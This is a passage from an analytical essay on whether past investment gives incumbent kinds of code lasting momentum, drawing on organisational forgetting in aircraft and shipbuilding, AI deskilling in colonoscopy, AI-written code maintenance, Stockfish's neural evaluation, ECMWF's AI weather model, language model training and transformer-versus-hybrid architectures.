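Experience follows the same stock equation, with planes as the investment. If 4% is lost each month, 61% of the original experience remains after a year, and experience levels off at 25 months' output when production is steady. Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year. Its experience would eventually have settled at about 88 planes' worth at 42 a year and about 8 at 4 a year, regardless of how many it had built in total.

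A company can lose experience without any employee forgetting anything. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't get the same people back. Under the union contract, senior workers could move into vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues, so a single opening could put as many as ten people into new positions. Experience with the original L-1011 also carried over poorly to a shorter model built in the same plants. Benkard estimates that the two shared only about 70% of their production tasks.

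Other economists think he overestimates forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had analysed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas. At that company and at Lockheed, costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. When the three economists allowed for strikes, parts shortages and airlines taking parts from unfinished planes, they could explain the costs of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 without organisational forgetting. They had no data on Lockheed's shortages, but when they used an indirect measure of them, forgetting explained less of Lockheed's costs too.

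The strikes are weak evidence about layoffs, because supervisors kept working and the strikers came back. Parts shortages are a more serious problem for Benkard. They tend to occur when a company increases production after a slump, which is also when he expects the effects of forgetting to show.

Estimates of how fast American shipyards lost knowledge in the Second World War vary even more. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, as saying that Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15 to 25% of their knowledge a month, and that Peter Thompson later lowered this to between 3 and 6%. In the abstract of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson uses records from the National Archives, allows for changes in what the yards built, and reports rates that are much smaller than earlier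 estimates and "may well be zero".

| Estimate | Loss per month | Left after a year without production | Level at which experience settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, ships | 15–25% | 3–14% | 4–7 months' output |
| Benkard, aircraft | 4% | 61% | 25 months' output |
| Thompson, ships, as Hidalgo reports it | 3–6% | 48–69% | 17–33 months' output |

Some organisations seem to lose very little of what they learn. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* followed the projects of an architectural engineering firm for seven years and found almost no loss of knowledge. Perhaps designers record more of what they learn in drawings and documents than riveters do, or the firm may have had steadier work and staff.

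Hand-written programs are an extreme case of keeping knowledge outside people's heads. A program left unused on a disk for ten years doesn't change, but the people who understand it may be gone. If three employees know why the invoice checker has its odd rules, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three have left is 17% after five years and 52% after ten. The checker would still approve invoices correctly, so the firm might not notice the loss until it needed to change a rule.

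### Doctors who work with AI

People can also lose skill while still doing a job if a machine takes over part of it. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

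The study covered 795 examinations before the change and 648 after. It didn't assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. However, the average number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

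A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
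|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. For experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty excludes a lasting drop quite as large as the Polish one but allows a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

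Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore be temporary. Three months is also a short time to lose decades of experience. A change in how doctors look at the screen would better explain such a fast decline. Both Zhou and the Norwegian team cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when AI marked the growths. Doctors could probably reverse such a habit quickly.

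A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because doctors at a single centre kept using AI for some examinations and not others. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, their unassisted detection rates didn't decline over three years, and the better doctors improved. The research team included developers of the AI system, and three years of practice could have hidden a small loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a signal, which suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

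All of these doctors had learned to examine patients without AI, so the studies can't show what happens to people who never learn. A hospital or firm that stops training newcomers could lose a skill completely even if none of its current staff get worse at it.

### Code written by code

AI now writes much of the new code that firms use, so how well that code can be maintained affects how long artificial code can keep a task. Hanson predicted that programs written by artificial code would be more modular than those people write, but less well organised and quicker to rot. People bring broad, well-integrated knowledge to each piece of code they write. A program has less such knowledge, writes much faster and has plenty of empty memory, so it will tend to add new code where a person would reorganise the old. His example was the compiler, which translates programmers' text into machine instructions.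 When the text changes, programmers rerun the compiler instead of editing its earlier output.

Language models are a harder case for this argument, because they learn from code that people wrote and can read a whole project before changing it. Experiments in which they work alone still support part of the prediction. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had coding agents repeatedly extend their own earlier programs as the requirements changed. A measure of structural decay rose in 77% of the runs, and the code became wordier in about as many. Compared with 473 Python projects, the agents' code scored twice as badly on structure and was 2.3 times as wordy. Better instructions cut the initial decay by up to 62%, but the code still got worse at each stage. No agent met all the requirements of any problem from start to finish. The test dates from March 2026, and stronger agents have appeared since.

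Studies of code in use are more favourable. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked nearly 650,000 lines added to 215 open-source projects to see whether programmers changed lines from AI agents sooner than lines from people. When each contribution was weighted equally, an AI line that had not yet been changed was about 17% less likely than a human one to be changed at any given time. The result varied with the agent, the date and the method of comparison. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up published in November, states in its subtitle that measurement choices "decide the verdict".

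Code may go unchanged because it is hard to change, as Lemire's wide database tables did. Programmers might leave AI code alone because it works, because they don't understand it, or because nobody needs that part of the program. To detect rot, a study would have to compare the effort needed to make similar changes to AI-written and human-written code of the same age.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examines a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, proposed code changes per developer had risen to about 1.8 times their earlier level. Changes that undid earlier ones rose to only 1.4 times, so the share of work that developers later reversed didn't go up. The share of proposals that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also approved about twice as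 many changes without comment.

That is good evidence against a flood of obviously broken code. It is weaker evidence against rot, because developers reverse changes that cause trouble soon after being added. A badly organised program can work for years before someone needs to alter it. With fewer people reading the code, developers might also take longer to notice problems.

Hanson's prediction is therefore best supported where agents extend their own work without help. Nobody has yet shown that it holds in projects where people choose what to keep. The *SlopCodeBench* results also don't show that the agents' code was more modular, which was the other part of the prediction. Hanson's compiler example suggests that the question may become less important. If a firm can have AI write a new invoice checker in a day, it can replace the old one instead of maintaining it, so it matters little that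 the old code would have been hard to maintain.

### When rewriting becomes cheap

*After Eating It, Software Will Bite The World* argues that a software supplier in an expanding market can let its product rot, because revenue from new customers will later pay for a rewrite. Hanson expects this to end when the world's population and economy shrink. Suppliers would then charge more and more to maintain old programs, and firms might regret having moved tasks to software. One reader objected that language models were already making software much cheaper to develop. If that continues, suppliers won't need growing revenue to pay for rewrites. Hanson still held in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) that people usually end up throwing systems away, and that reorganising the code only delays this.

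Cheaper rewriting lowers the one-off cost in the switching rule. If AI cuts the cost of replacing the established insurer's code from $100,000 to $25,000, the insurer needs only 6,250 future claims to justify the switch.

How far the price of rewriting code falls depends on what it costs to check the result. Suppose each AI attempt at rewriting one part of a program costs $2, and one attempt in ten is right. If a computer can check each attempt for almost nothing, a correct version costs $20 on average. If each check takes $60 of an employee's time, it costs $620. If AI attempts become ten times cheaper, the first figure falls to $2 but the second only to $602. A higher success rate would lower both figures, but cheaper attempts alone make a large difference proportionally only when checking is cheap too.

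An old system can often provide that check. In 2026, hobbyists used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that had previously taken teams of volunteers years. This work suits AI agents because a computer can automatically compare the result with the original. An agent can try thousands of versions of a function overnight and keep the one that matches.

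The same approach suits many migrations from COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960 that some banks still use. A bank can run the old and new programs on the same transactions and compare every balance. A firm that processes invoices could do the same with five years of records, or 250,000 invoices. If one invoice in 10,000 involves a supplier merger, about 25 of these would, while a trial on 1,000 invoices would probably include none.

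Matching the old system isn't always enough, or even desirable. A COBOL program may contain a mistake that the bank wants to correct, and a test that compares balances would count the correction as an error. Programmers who move software out of C, an older language, often do so because C programs can accidentally overwrite their own memory. They want the new program to give the same answers as the old one on ordinary inputs but different answers on inputs an attacker could exploit, so someone has to decide which differences are faults. Comparing outputs also doesn't measure how easy the new code will be to change, and it covers only the cases the firm has tried.

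Clerks are harder to replace in this way. The firm has records of which invoices they approved, but two good clerks might disagree about a disputed bill, and the records may leave out a phone call that settled the matter. An automatic comparison would then count some sensible decisions as errors. If rewriting code is cheap, tasks should therefore move from one program to another before the harder tasks move from people to programs. When AI translates a COBOL program into a newer language, the result is still a conventional program, so the same kind of code continues to do the task.

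AI also makes it cheaper to keep the old system. It can explain undocumented rules after the people who wrote them have left, write missing tests and fix faults that nobody had time for. If this cuts the insurer's cost from $10 a claim to $7, while the replacement still costs $6 a claim, switching saves $1 a claim instead of $4. Even with the replacement's price down to $25,000, the insurer needs 25,000 future claims to justify it, the same number as before AI.

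## When a rival inherits the investment

A rival kind of code can often take over part of the investment made in an older kind, although Hanson's claim about momentum assumes that investment stays with the kind of code that received it. For example, a bank can check a new program against its old COBOL system. Decades of corrections went into the old system, so programmers can use its outputs to find where the new program goes wrong.

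A firm that has spent ten years working on a rule-based invoice checker has rules in a particular programming language and programmers who know where to look when something breaks. A neural network can't use either. But the firm also has 500,000 old invoices, each with a decision, test cases that programmers wrote after past mistakes, an agreed definition of a duplicate bill, and a standard format for orders. These would help a neural network at least as much as another rule-based program.

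Investment is specific to a kind of code if only that kind can use the results, and transferable if a rival can use them too. Internal structure is usually specific. Recorded outputs, test cases, problem definitions, tools and standards are usually transferable, although converting them for a rival may take work. The same knowledge can exist in both forms. A clerk's sense of which suppliers to distrust is specific while it stays in the clerk's head, but the firm's records contain the clerk's past decisions about those suppliers, and a neural network can learn from them even if nobody knows how the clerk reached them.

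### Chess: a new evaluation in an old engine

A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, and evaluates how good each resulting position is. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, used to evaluate positions with formulas that experts had written by hand and tuned over many test games. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers added a neural network in August 2020 to evaluate positions within the existing search.

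In 60,000 fast test games, Stockfish with the network was 93 points stronger on chess's Elo rating scale than Stockfish with the hand-written evaluation. A lead of that size means taking 63% of the available game points. In another 40,000 games with more computing power, the lead was 89. According to the notes for Stockfish 14, the program gained about 80 Elo points a year over five years, so the new evaluation raised its rating more than an average year of development did.

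The network succeeded so quickly because most of what it needed already existed. It used Stockfish's search code and, with some changes, the developers' testing system. Large neural networks usually need graphics chips, but this one ran on the same ordinary processors as the old formulas because the computer only has to recalculate part of it after each move. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) credits the design to Yu Nasu, who introduced it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and reports that nearly all top engines now use it. The network evaluates positions better than the old formulas did, but the engine typically examines only about half as many per second.

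Even the network's judgement came partly from existing engines. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes the usual way to start such a network, in which an existing engine studies each position deeply and gives it a score, and the network learns to predict the score. This is an example of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If $T(x)$ is the teacher's score for position $x$ and $f(x)$ is the network's, training adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce the average error

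$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i)-T(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose the teacher estimates White's chance of winning at 62% and the network's estimate is 50%. The training procedure slightly changes the network's internal numbers to move its estimate towards 62%, then goes on to the next position. The network's internal workings don't have to resemble the teacher's. The network also learns more from the teacher's estimate than from the result of a game, which would show only whether White won, lost or drew.

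A student network can become better than its teacher this way. The teacher's score comes from looking many moves ahead, so it is more accurate than the teacher's evaluation of the position without search. The student learns to approximate that score without looking ahead. Developers can then put the network into the search, have the stronger engine score the positions again, and train the next network on those scores.

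Stockfish later learned from a rival as well. The network in version 14 was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns from games against itself, and billions more evaluated by Stockfish. By 2026, the training data for Stockfish 19 had grown to hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. That version gained up to 44 points over the previous one.

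The developers kept the hand-written evaluation at first. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, they found in August 2020 that they could gain 20 points by using the old formulas, which were faster, whenever one side was far ahead in pieces. They also kept the formulas in the hope of using them to improve the network or the search, but Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* records that this never happened. In July 2023, the developers deleted the formulas, which made up about a quarter of the program, and lost only about 2 points. A second, smaller network took over the quick judgements in the next release, and version 19 has dropped that too.

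Years of expert tuning therefore kept the old evaluation in use for about three more years, in a minor role. The hand-written search is still there, and the developers of Stockfish 18 refined it heavily. It may have lasted because of momentum, or because hand-written code is the better way to search. We can't tell which from chess, because a fair comparison would require putting as much work into a different kind of search.

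### Weather: a challenger that still needs the incumbent

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has spent decades on a program that calculates the weather from the laws of physics. On 25 February 2025, the centre began running an AI model alongside that program. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI model outperformed leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

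The AI model learned largely from a record called ERA5, which Pinnington (2026) describes as a blend of observations and physics covering more than 50 years. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so a physics model makes a short forecast of the whole atmosphere, which a computer then corrects to fit the measurements. The result is a complete map of the weather at each hour. During training, the AI model receives one map, predicts the map six hours later and learns from its error. To forecast 15 days ahead, it repeats this six-hour step 60 times, using each prediction as the input for the next.

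So the makers of the physics model had, in effect, been preparing training data for its rival long before the rival existed. By spring 2026, the AI model's errors were 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables in forecasts up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Its rain forecasts were as good as those the physics model issued up to a day later. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones much better, though it tended to underestimate their strength. ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026, and the new AI version also forecast waves and snow cover better than the new physics version.

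The AI model's advantage varies. ECMWF (2026) found that it typically made 10 to 20% fewer large errors in winter temperatures outside the tropics, but it wasn't always better over Europe. Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, who work at the centre, treat its ability to predict extreme events as an open question. The AI model's grid points are 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics model. ERA5, the record it learned from, has about the same spacing, and a record that coarse blurs the centre of a cyclone. The AI model may make cyclones too weak partly because it learned this fault from ERA5.

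The AI model depends on the incumbent physics-based system for its daily forecasts as well as its training. ECMWF explains that each forecast starts from a map of current conditions that the physics-based system produces. If the centre switched that system off, the AI model would have nothing to start from. New investment in the physics can therefore improve the AI forecasts too. The physics-based forecasts improved more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade, and if part of that gain came from better starting maps, the AI forecasts should also have improved.

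Pinnington's group is working on a way around this, an AI system that forecasts directly from observations. If it succeeds, AI could take over preparing the maps too. Until then, the two kinds of code share the task, with the physics model preparing the maps that the AI model needs.

### Language models: learning from what people wrote

A language model starts with an even larger inheritance, because people had spent centuries writing down what they knew and had put much of it online before anyone wanted to train a machine on it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* stresses that such models depend on this machine-readable work and reorganise what people have made.

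Imitation training passes the investment on one small piece at a time. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose a clerk once wrote to a colleague, "I held this bill because the delivery was short." After "because the delivery was", the model might give "short" a probability of 5%. Training then adjusts the model to make that word more likely. The error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word the clerk wrote, so it falls from 3.0 to 0.7 as $p$ rises from 5% to 50%. To predict such words well across billions of documents, a model has to learn some of the reasons people had for writing them.

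Developers then pay accountants, lawyers or programmers to write demonstrations, which are good answers to difficult requests, and train the model to imitate them in the same way. They can also distil a large model by training a smaller, cheaper one on its answers, much as Stockfish's network learned from Leela's scores.

Imitation also makes it possible to learn by trial and error, which AI researchers call reinforcement learning. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a program gets feedback only if the final answer is right. A program that picks each step at random from ten options will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, too rarely to learn anything. If imitation has taught it to get each step right 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts. It can then learn from those successes and improve beyond the examples it imitated.

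In Hanson's terms, the past output of brain code became the challenger's starting capital. That output leaves out skills that people rarely describe, such as scrubbing a pan. Learning from it is also inefficient. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that these models usually train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. A trainee clerk needs far less. But a developer pays for this training only once and can then run the same model in thousands of firms.

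Language models also benefit from complementary investments that people made for each other, including ordinary language, email, manuals and report templates. Other complements, such as legal accountability, don't transfer so easily, because a court can hold an accountant responsible for a false signature but can't hold a model responsible.

This weakens Hanson's argument that a new category of software starts at a disadvantage. Language models started with little investment of their own, but they could draw on the large investment people had already made for brains.

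### The bitter lesson

The case against lasting momentum predates today's language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He attributes this mainly to the falling cost of computation. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computation.

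His examples cover several decades. In 1997 a chess computer used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. A similar shift happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods defeated programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less. Computer vision researchers also discarded their hand-designed methods of finding edges and shapes.

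Sutton also explains why researchers keep choosing the losing approach. Building in knowledge always helps at first, while computation becomes much cheaper only over slightly longer than a typical research project. Working on one approach takes time away from the other, and researchers develop "psychological commitments" to the one they have invested in. Past investment can also hold an approach back, because built-in knowledge can complicate a program so much that it becomes harder to use more computation.

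If Sutton is right, built-in knowledge delays the point at which a general method catches up, and the length of the delay depends mostly on how fast the price of computation falls. Suppose built-in knowledge helps a program as much as 100 times the computation would. If the price of computation halves every two years, a general method on the same budget catches up in just over 13 years. If the knowledge helped as much as 1,000 times the computation, catching up would take less than seven years longer.

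Chess broadly supports him, since Stockfish's developers kept its search and deleted hand-written knowledge. But they still choose what information the network receives. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added others for pairs of pawns. Both additions made the engine stronger. In weather forecasting, *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that limits which keep the model's outputs physically consistent substantially improved its rain forecasts. Some knowledge about a problem evidently still helps a general method, at least at today's scale.

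Language models are harder to classify. Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because such systems won't be limited by the supply of human text. Patel doubts that starting from human data does much harm. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, he notes, first learned from human games and still became superhuman at Go, although AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better. He adds that reinforcement learning could not have produced a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a model that had first learned from people.

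Sutton and Patel disagree less than it might appear. In the later Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, and says that prior knowledge and learning ought to work together, though in practice they have conflicted. Patel thinks that methods that don't need to start from human data will probably win eventually. They disagree about whether researchers who begin with human data will move on when it stops helping.

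Much of the confusion about the bitter lesson comes from treating all human knowledge alike. The lesson applies most clearly to knowledge that people build into a program's structure, such as an expert's formula for king safety, which extra computation does little to improve. If the same expert's games are used as training data, a larger network with more computation can learn more from them. The lesson applies to training data only once the data run out or start to limit the learner.

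### Is a trained network a separate kind of code?

The comment on Overcoming Bias that counted neural networks as artificial code also conceded that experience so far didn't reveal much about how they differ from the rest of it. Putting them there was reasonable when they did only a small share of the work. Judged by the differences that Hanson himself lists in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, today's language models don't fit neatly on either side:

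| | Brain code | Hand-written program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits easily into parts that work alone | No | Usually | No |
| Keeps memory separate from processing | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Calculates many things at once | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Keeps learning separate from doing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can move to other hardware | Not yet | Yes | Yes |

A language model's internal structure is closer to a brain's than to a hand-written program's, but people can copy, store and restart the model like any other program. It differs from both in origin. Brains come from evolution and a lifetime of learning, people write programs by reasoning about small pieces, and trained networks such as language models come from automatic adjustment to examples.

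The best argument against this is about descent. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson writes that most of the "genes" that shape human behaviour have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs the same cultural traits, such as humour, friendship and respect for law, so he considers AIs literal descendants of humanity. By that standard, a language model that learned from human writing is more closely related to brain code than an invoice program is.

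Classifying code by descent is a sensible way to decide what people should care about, but it makes momentum impossible to test. If a language model counted as brain code because it learned from brain code, a firm that replaced all its clerks with the model would still have brain code doing the task. The incumbent could then never lose the task to anything that had learned from it. Classifying code by how people make and maintain it avoids this problem. It also fits what the firm would notice, since the firm would need different suppliers, hardware and staff.

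Classifying language models as artificial code creates a different problem. Hanson expects artificial code to handle narrow, fast-changing details while brains manage the big picture, because artificial code is modular and poorly integrated. That describes hand-written programs, but a language model can read a whole correspondence and weigh many considerations at once. His forecast may therefore be right about the programs of 2019 but wrong about artificial code in general.

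### How much momentum is left

The learning curve gives a way to work out how much an inheritance matters. Suppose an incumbent has 1,000 uses' worth of experience, costs fall 20% with each doubling, and the challenger's design is exactly as good. The challenger can copy part of the experience and has to make up the rest itself:

| Share of experience it can't copy | Uses it has to make up | Cost of its first use, relative to the incumbent's |
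|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 9.2 times |
| 90% | 900 | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 500 | 1.25 times |
| 10% | 100 | 1.03 times |

In the middle column, momentum is proportional to the share of the investment that a rival cannot copy. A rival that can copy half of the investment has half as much work to repeat, plus the work of copying. The difference in running cost falls much faster, because the earliest experience on a learning curve lowers running cost the most. Copying just a tenth of the investment removes most of that difference.

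The calculation makes copying look easier than it is because it treats all experience as alike. Records contain many common cases and very few rare ones, so what remains after the first tenth may include the merged suppliers and disputed bills on which mistakes cost the most. A challenger could then match the incumbent on an average invoice and still be too risky to use.

The share should also leave out anything the rival doesn't need. Stockfish's network couldn't use the hand-written formulas, but this gave the formulas almost no protection, because the network had learned to judge positions without them. The physics-based weather system is better protected, because its rival has already learned from decades of its maps but still needs a new one for every forecast.

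How much a rival can copy depends partly on who controls the records. The Stockfish developers said it was essential that they could freely use and combine Leela's data and their own. If Leela's owners had kept its scores secret, the same investment would have protected Leela instead of helping Stockfish. A company that sells invoice software could forbid its customers from training a rival on the program's decisions. Clerks usually have no such control, because their decisions belong to the firm. If the firm asks them to write down why they held each bill, their work becomes more useful to their colleagues and easier for a model to learn.

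## Rival AI methods, and whether momentum can keep a worse one in place

A new AI method can often learn from the same records as an older one, but it has to run on chips and software that engineers built for the older one. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Suitable chips and software are complementary investments, so the hardware lottery is one way momentum can arise between rival kinds of artificial code.

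The time a computer needs for a job is

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{chip's top speed} \times \text{share of that speed the method can use}}$$

Suppose a chip can do 100 trillion operations a second. An established method needs 1,000 trillion operations for a job and can use half of the chip's speed, so it takes 20 seconds. A new method needs only 500 trillion operations but can use just a tenth of the speed, so it takes 50 seconds. On an equally fast chip that let it use half of the speed, the new method would take 10 seconds. Researchers who compare running times on the first chip will see that the new method takes two and a half times as long, although it needs half as many operations.

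### How neural networks lost the lottery and then won it

Neural networks were once the new method in this position, because their main ideas existed long before researchers had graphics chips to run them on. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each number inside a network contributed to an error. Hooker dates it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988.

The main obstacle was the ordinary processor, which handles complicated instructions well but fetches its data from memory through a single channel. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million simple, independent multiplications, and an ordinary processor doing them spends much of its time waiting for data. Graphics chips do many simple calculations at once, because the pixels of an image need the same treatment. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise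 cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Essays from the early 1980s had already argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. Engineers did build parallel machines, but most suited symbolic AI, the dominant approach at the time, in which programs reason with hand-written rules. Symbolic AI also had its own programming languages, LISP and Prolog, which AI students were expected to learn until the mid-1990s. A few companies and laboratories made chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market, they couldn't afford to keep improving the chips. The video game market eventually paid for the parallel hardware that neural networks needed.

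Since then, the same mechanism has favoured neural networks, especially the most common designs. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips, which engineers had optimised for multiplying large tables of numbers. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so chip makers designed for methods that already had paying users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models. Chips optimised for the transformer, the design behind current models, could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time.

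Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may have failed because of the chips or because they weren't very good. Neural networks are a clearer case only because someone eventually ran them on suitable hardware.

### Challengers to the transformer

The transformer's central operation is attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a text 100 times longer needs about 10,000 times as many. The main rival methods use recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token. Attention is like a clerk who rereads all of a supplier's correspondence before answering each letter, while a recurrent layer is like a clerk who relies on a single page of notes. The notes are much quicker to use, but they may leave out a detail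 the clerk later needs.

Attempts to do without attention entirely have stayed fairly small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes the best-known ones as having fewer than 15 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, whereas leading open models have hundreds of billions or more. Mixtures have done much better. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 published model designs by whether they used one main mechanism or combined several:

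| Period | One main mechanism | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 16 | 9 |
| 2026, to 22 September | 10 | 17 |

These figures overstate the challengers' success, because Tan and colleagues also count a model as a hybrid if it combines different types of attention. They separately examined eleven of the best models whose parameters anyone can download. Five use recurrent layers, which make up about three-quarters of the layers in each. Only one of the eleven uses full attention in every layer, but all of them keep some way to look up individual earlier tokens. So the challengers now do much of the transformer's work but have not replaced it.

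*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a fair comparison between a transformer and a partly recurrent model. The team started from Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters. Three-quarters of its attention layers cover only the last few thousand tokens, and the team replaced those with recurrent layers while keeping almost everything else the same. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% less training text. In a test of finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9. The hybrid scored 85.0 when the team used a different method to prepare it for long texts.

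That result came from the first and largest stage of training. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a newsletter post by a member of the team, describes the later stages, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The hybrid should have been more efficient to train there too, because it needs less memory while writing long answers. But the open-source software for running such models was immature, and the team had to switch off several speed improvements to avoid numerical errors. As a result, the hybrid needed more computing power than the transformer to learn by trial and error. It did better than the transformer on knowledge but worse on long reasoning. The writer's best guess is that the training examples, many of them from other models, suited the new design less well.

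This is the same kind of momentum as in the invoice example, where a challenger needs more resources today than it would with equal past investment. It may be short-lived, since according to the post the software problems would take another three to six months to fix. The weaker reasoning is harder to interpret because it could come from unsuitable examples or from the design itself.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, faced the same uncertainty. It had used a hybrid in earlier models but went back to full attention for its M2 model in late 2025. Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* gives two main reasons. One is that the software for more efficient kinds of attention was much less mature, which reflects past investment. The other is that the company's hybrids had matched full attention in small tests but were clearly worse at complex reasoning when they were larger, which sounds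 more like a matter of merit. LMSYS (2025), which develops software for running language models, called the decision pragmatic and not a rejection of efficient attention. By June 2026, MiniMax had changed course again. In its M3 model, 57 of the 60 layers look up only selected parts of the earlier text.

Small tests can mislead in this way even when researchers control them carefully. Merrill and colleagues also tried hybrids with an older type of recurrent layer, Mamba2. These beat the transformer on average at all six sizes up to 760 million parameters but lost to it at 1 billion, so a laboratory that had stopped at 760 million would have picked the design that did worse at the larger size.

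Attention also has strengths. A fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves a related limit for a task in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Even exponentially more linear-attention layers, a type of recurrent layer, can replace very little full attention there. Merrill and colleagues show that mixtures of the two types of layer can do some things that neither can do alone. So the attention that remains in hybrids is probably there mostly on merit.

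A laboratory can sometimes make a hybrid by converting a trained transformer instead of training a new model from scratch. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) deals with this conversion, where the difficulty is deciding which layers must keep full attention. If this works well, the hybrid keeps most of what the transformer learned. MiniMax tried something similar by continuing to train an existing model with attention restricted to recent tokens in some layers, but it failed. Sun explains that many of a model's attention patterns form early in training and barely change afterwards.

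Other challengers don't compete for language tasks. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a start-up called Accelerated Understanding unveiled a model that can handle more data at once than a single computer might manage. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), the model uses neural operators instead of a transformer and predicts how physical processes change over space and time. Most of the investment in transformers has gone into text, so it gives them less of an advantage in physics.

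### Google DeepMind's argument that the current approach will continue

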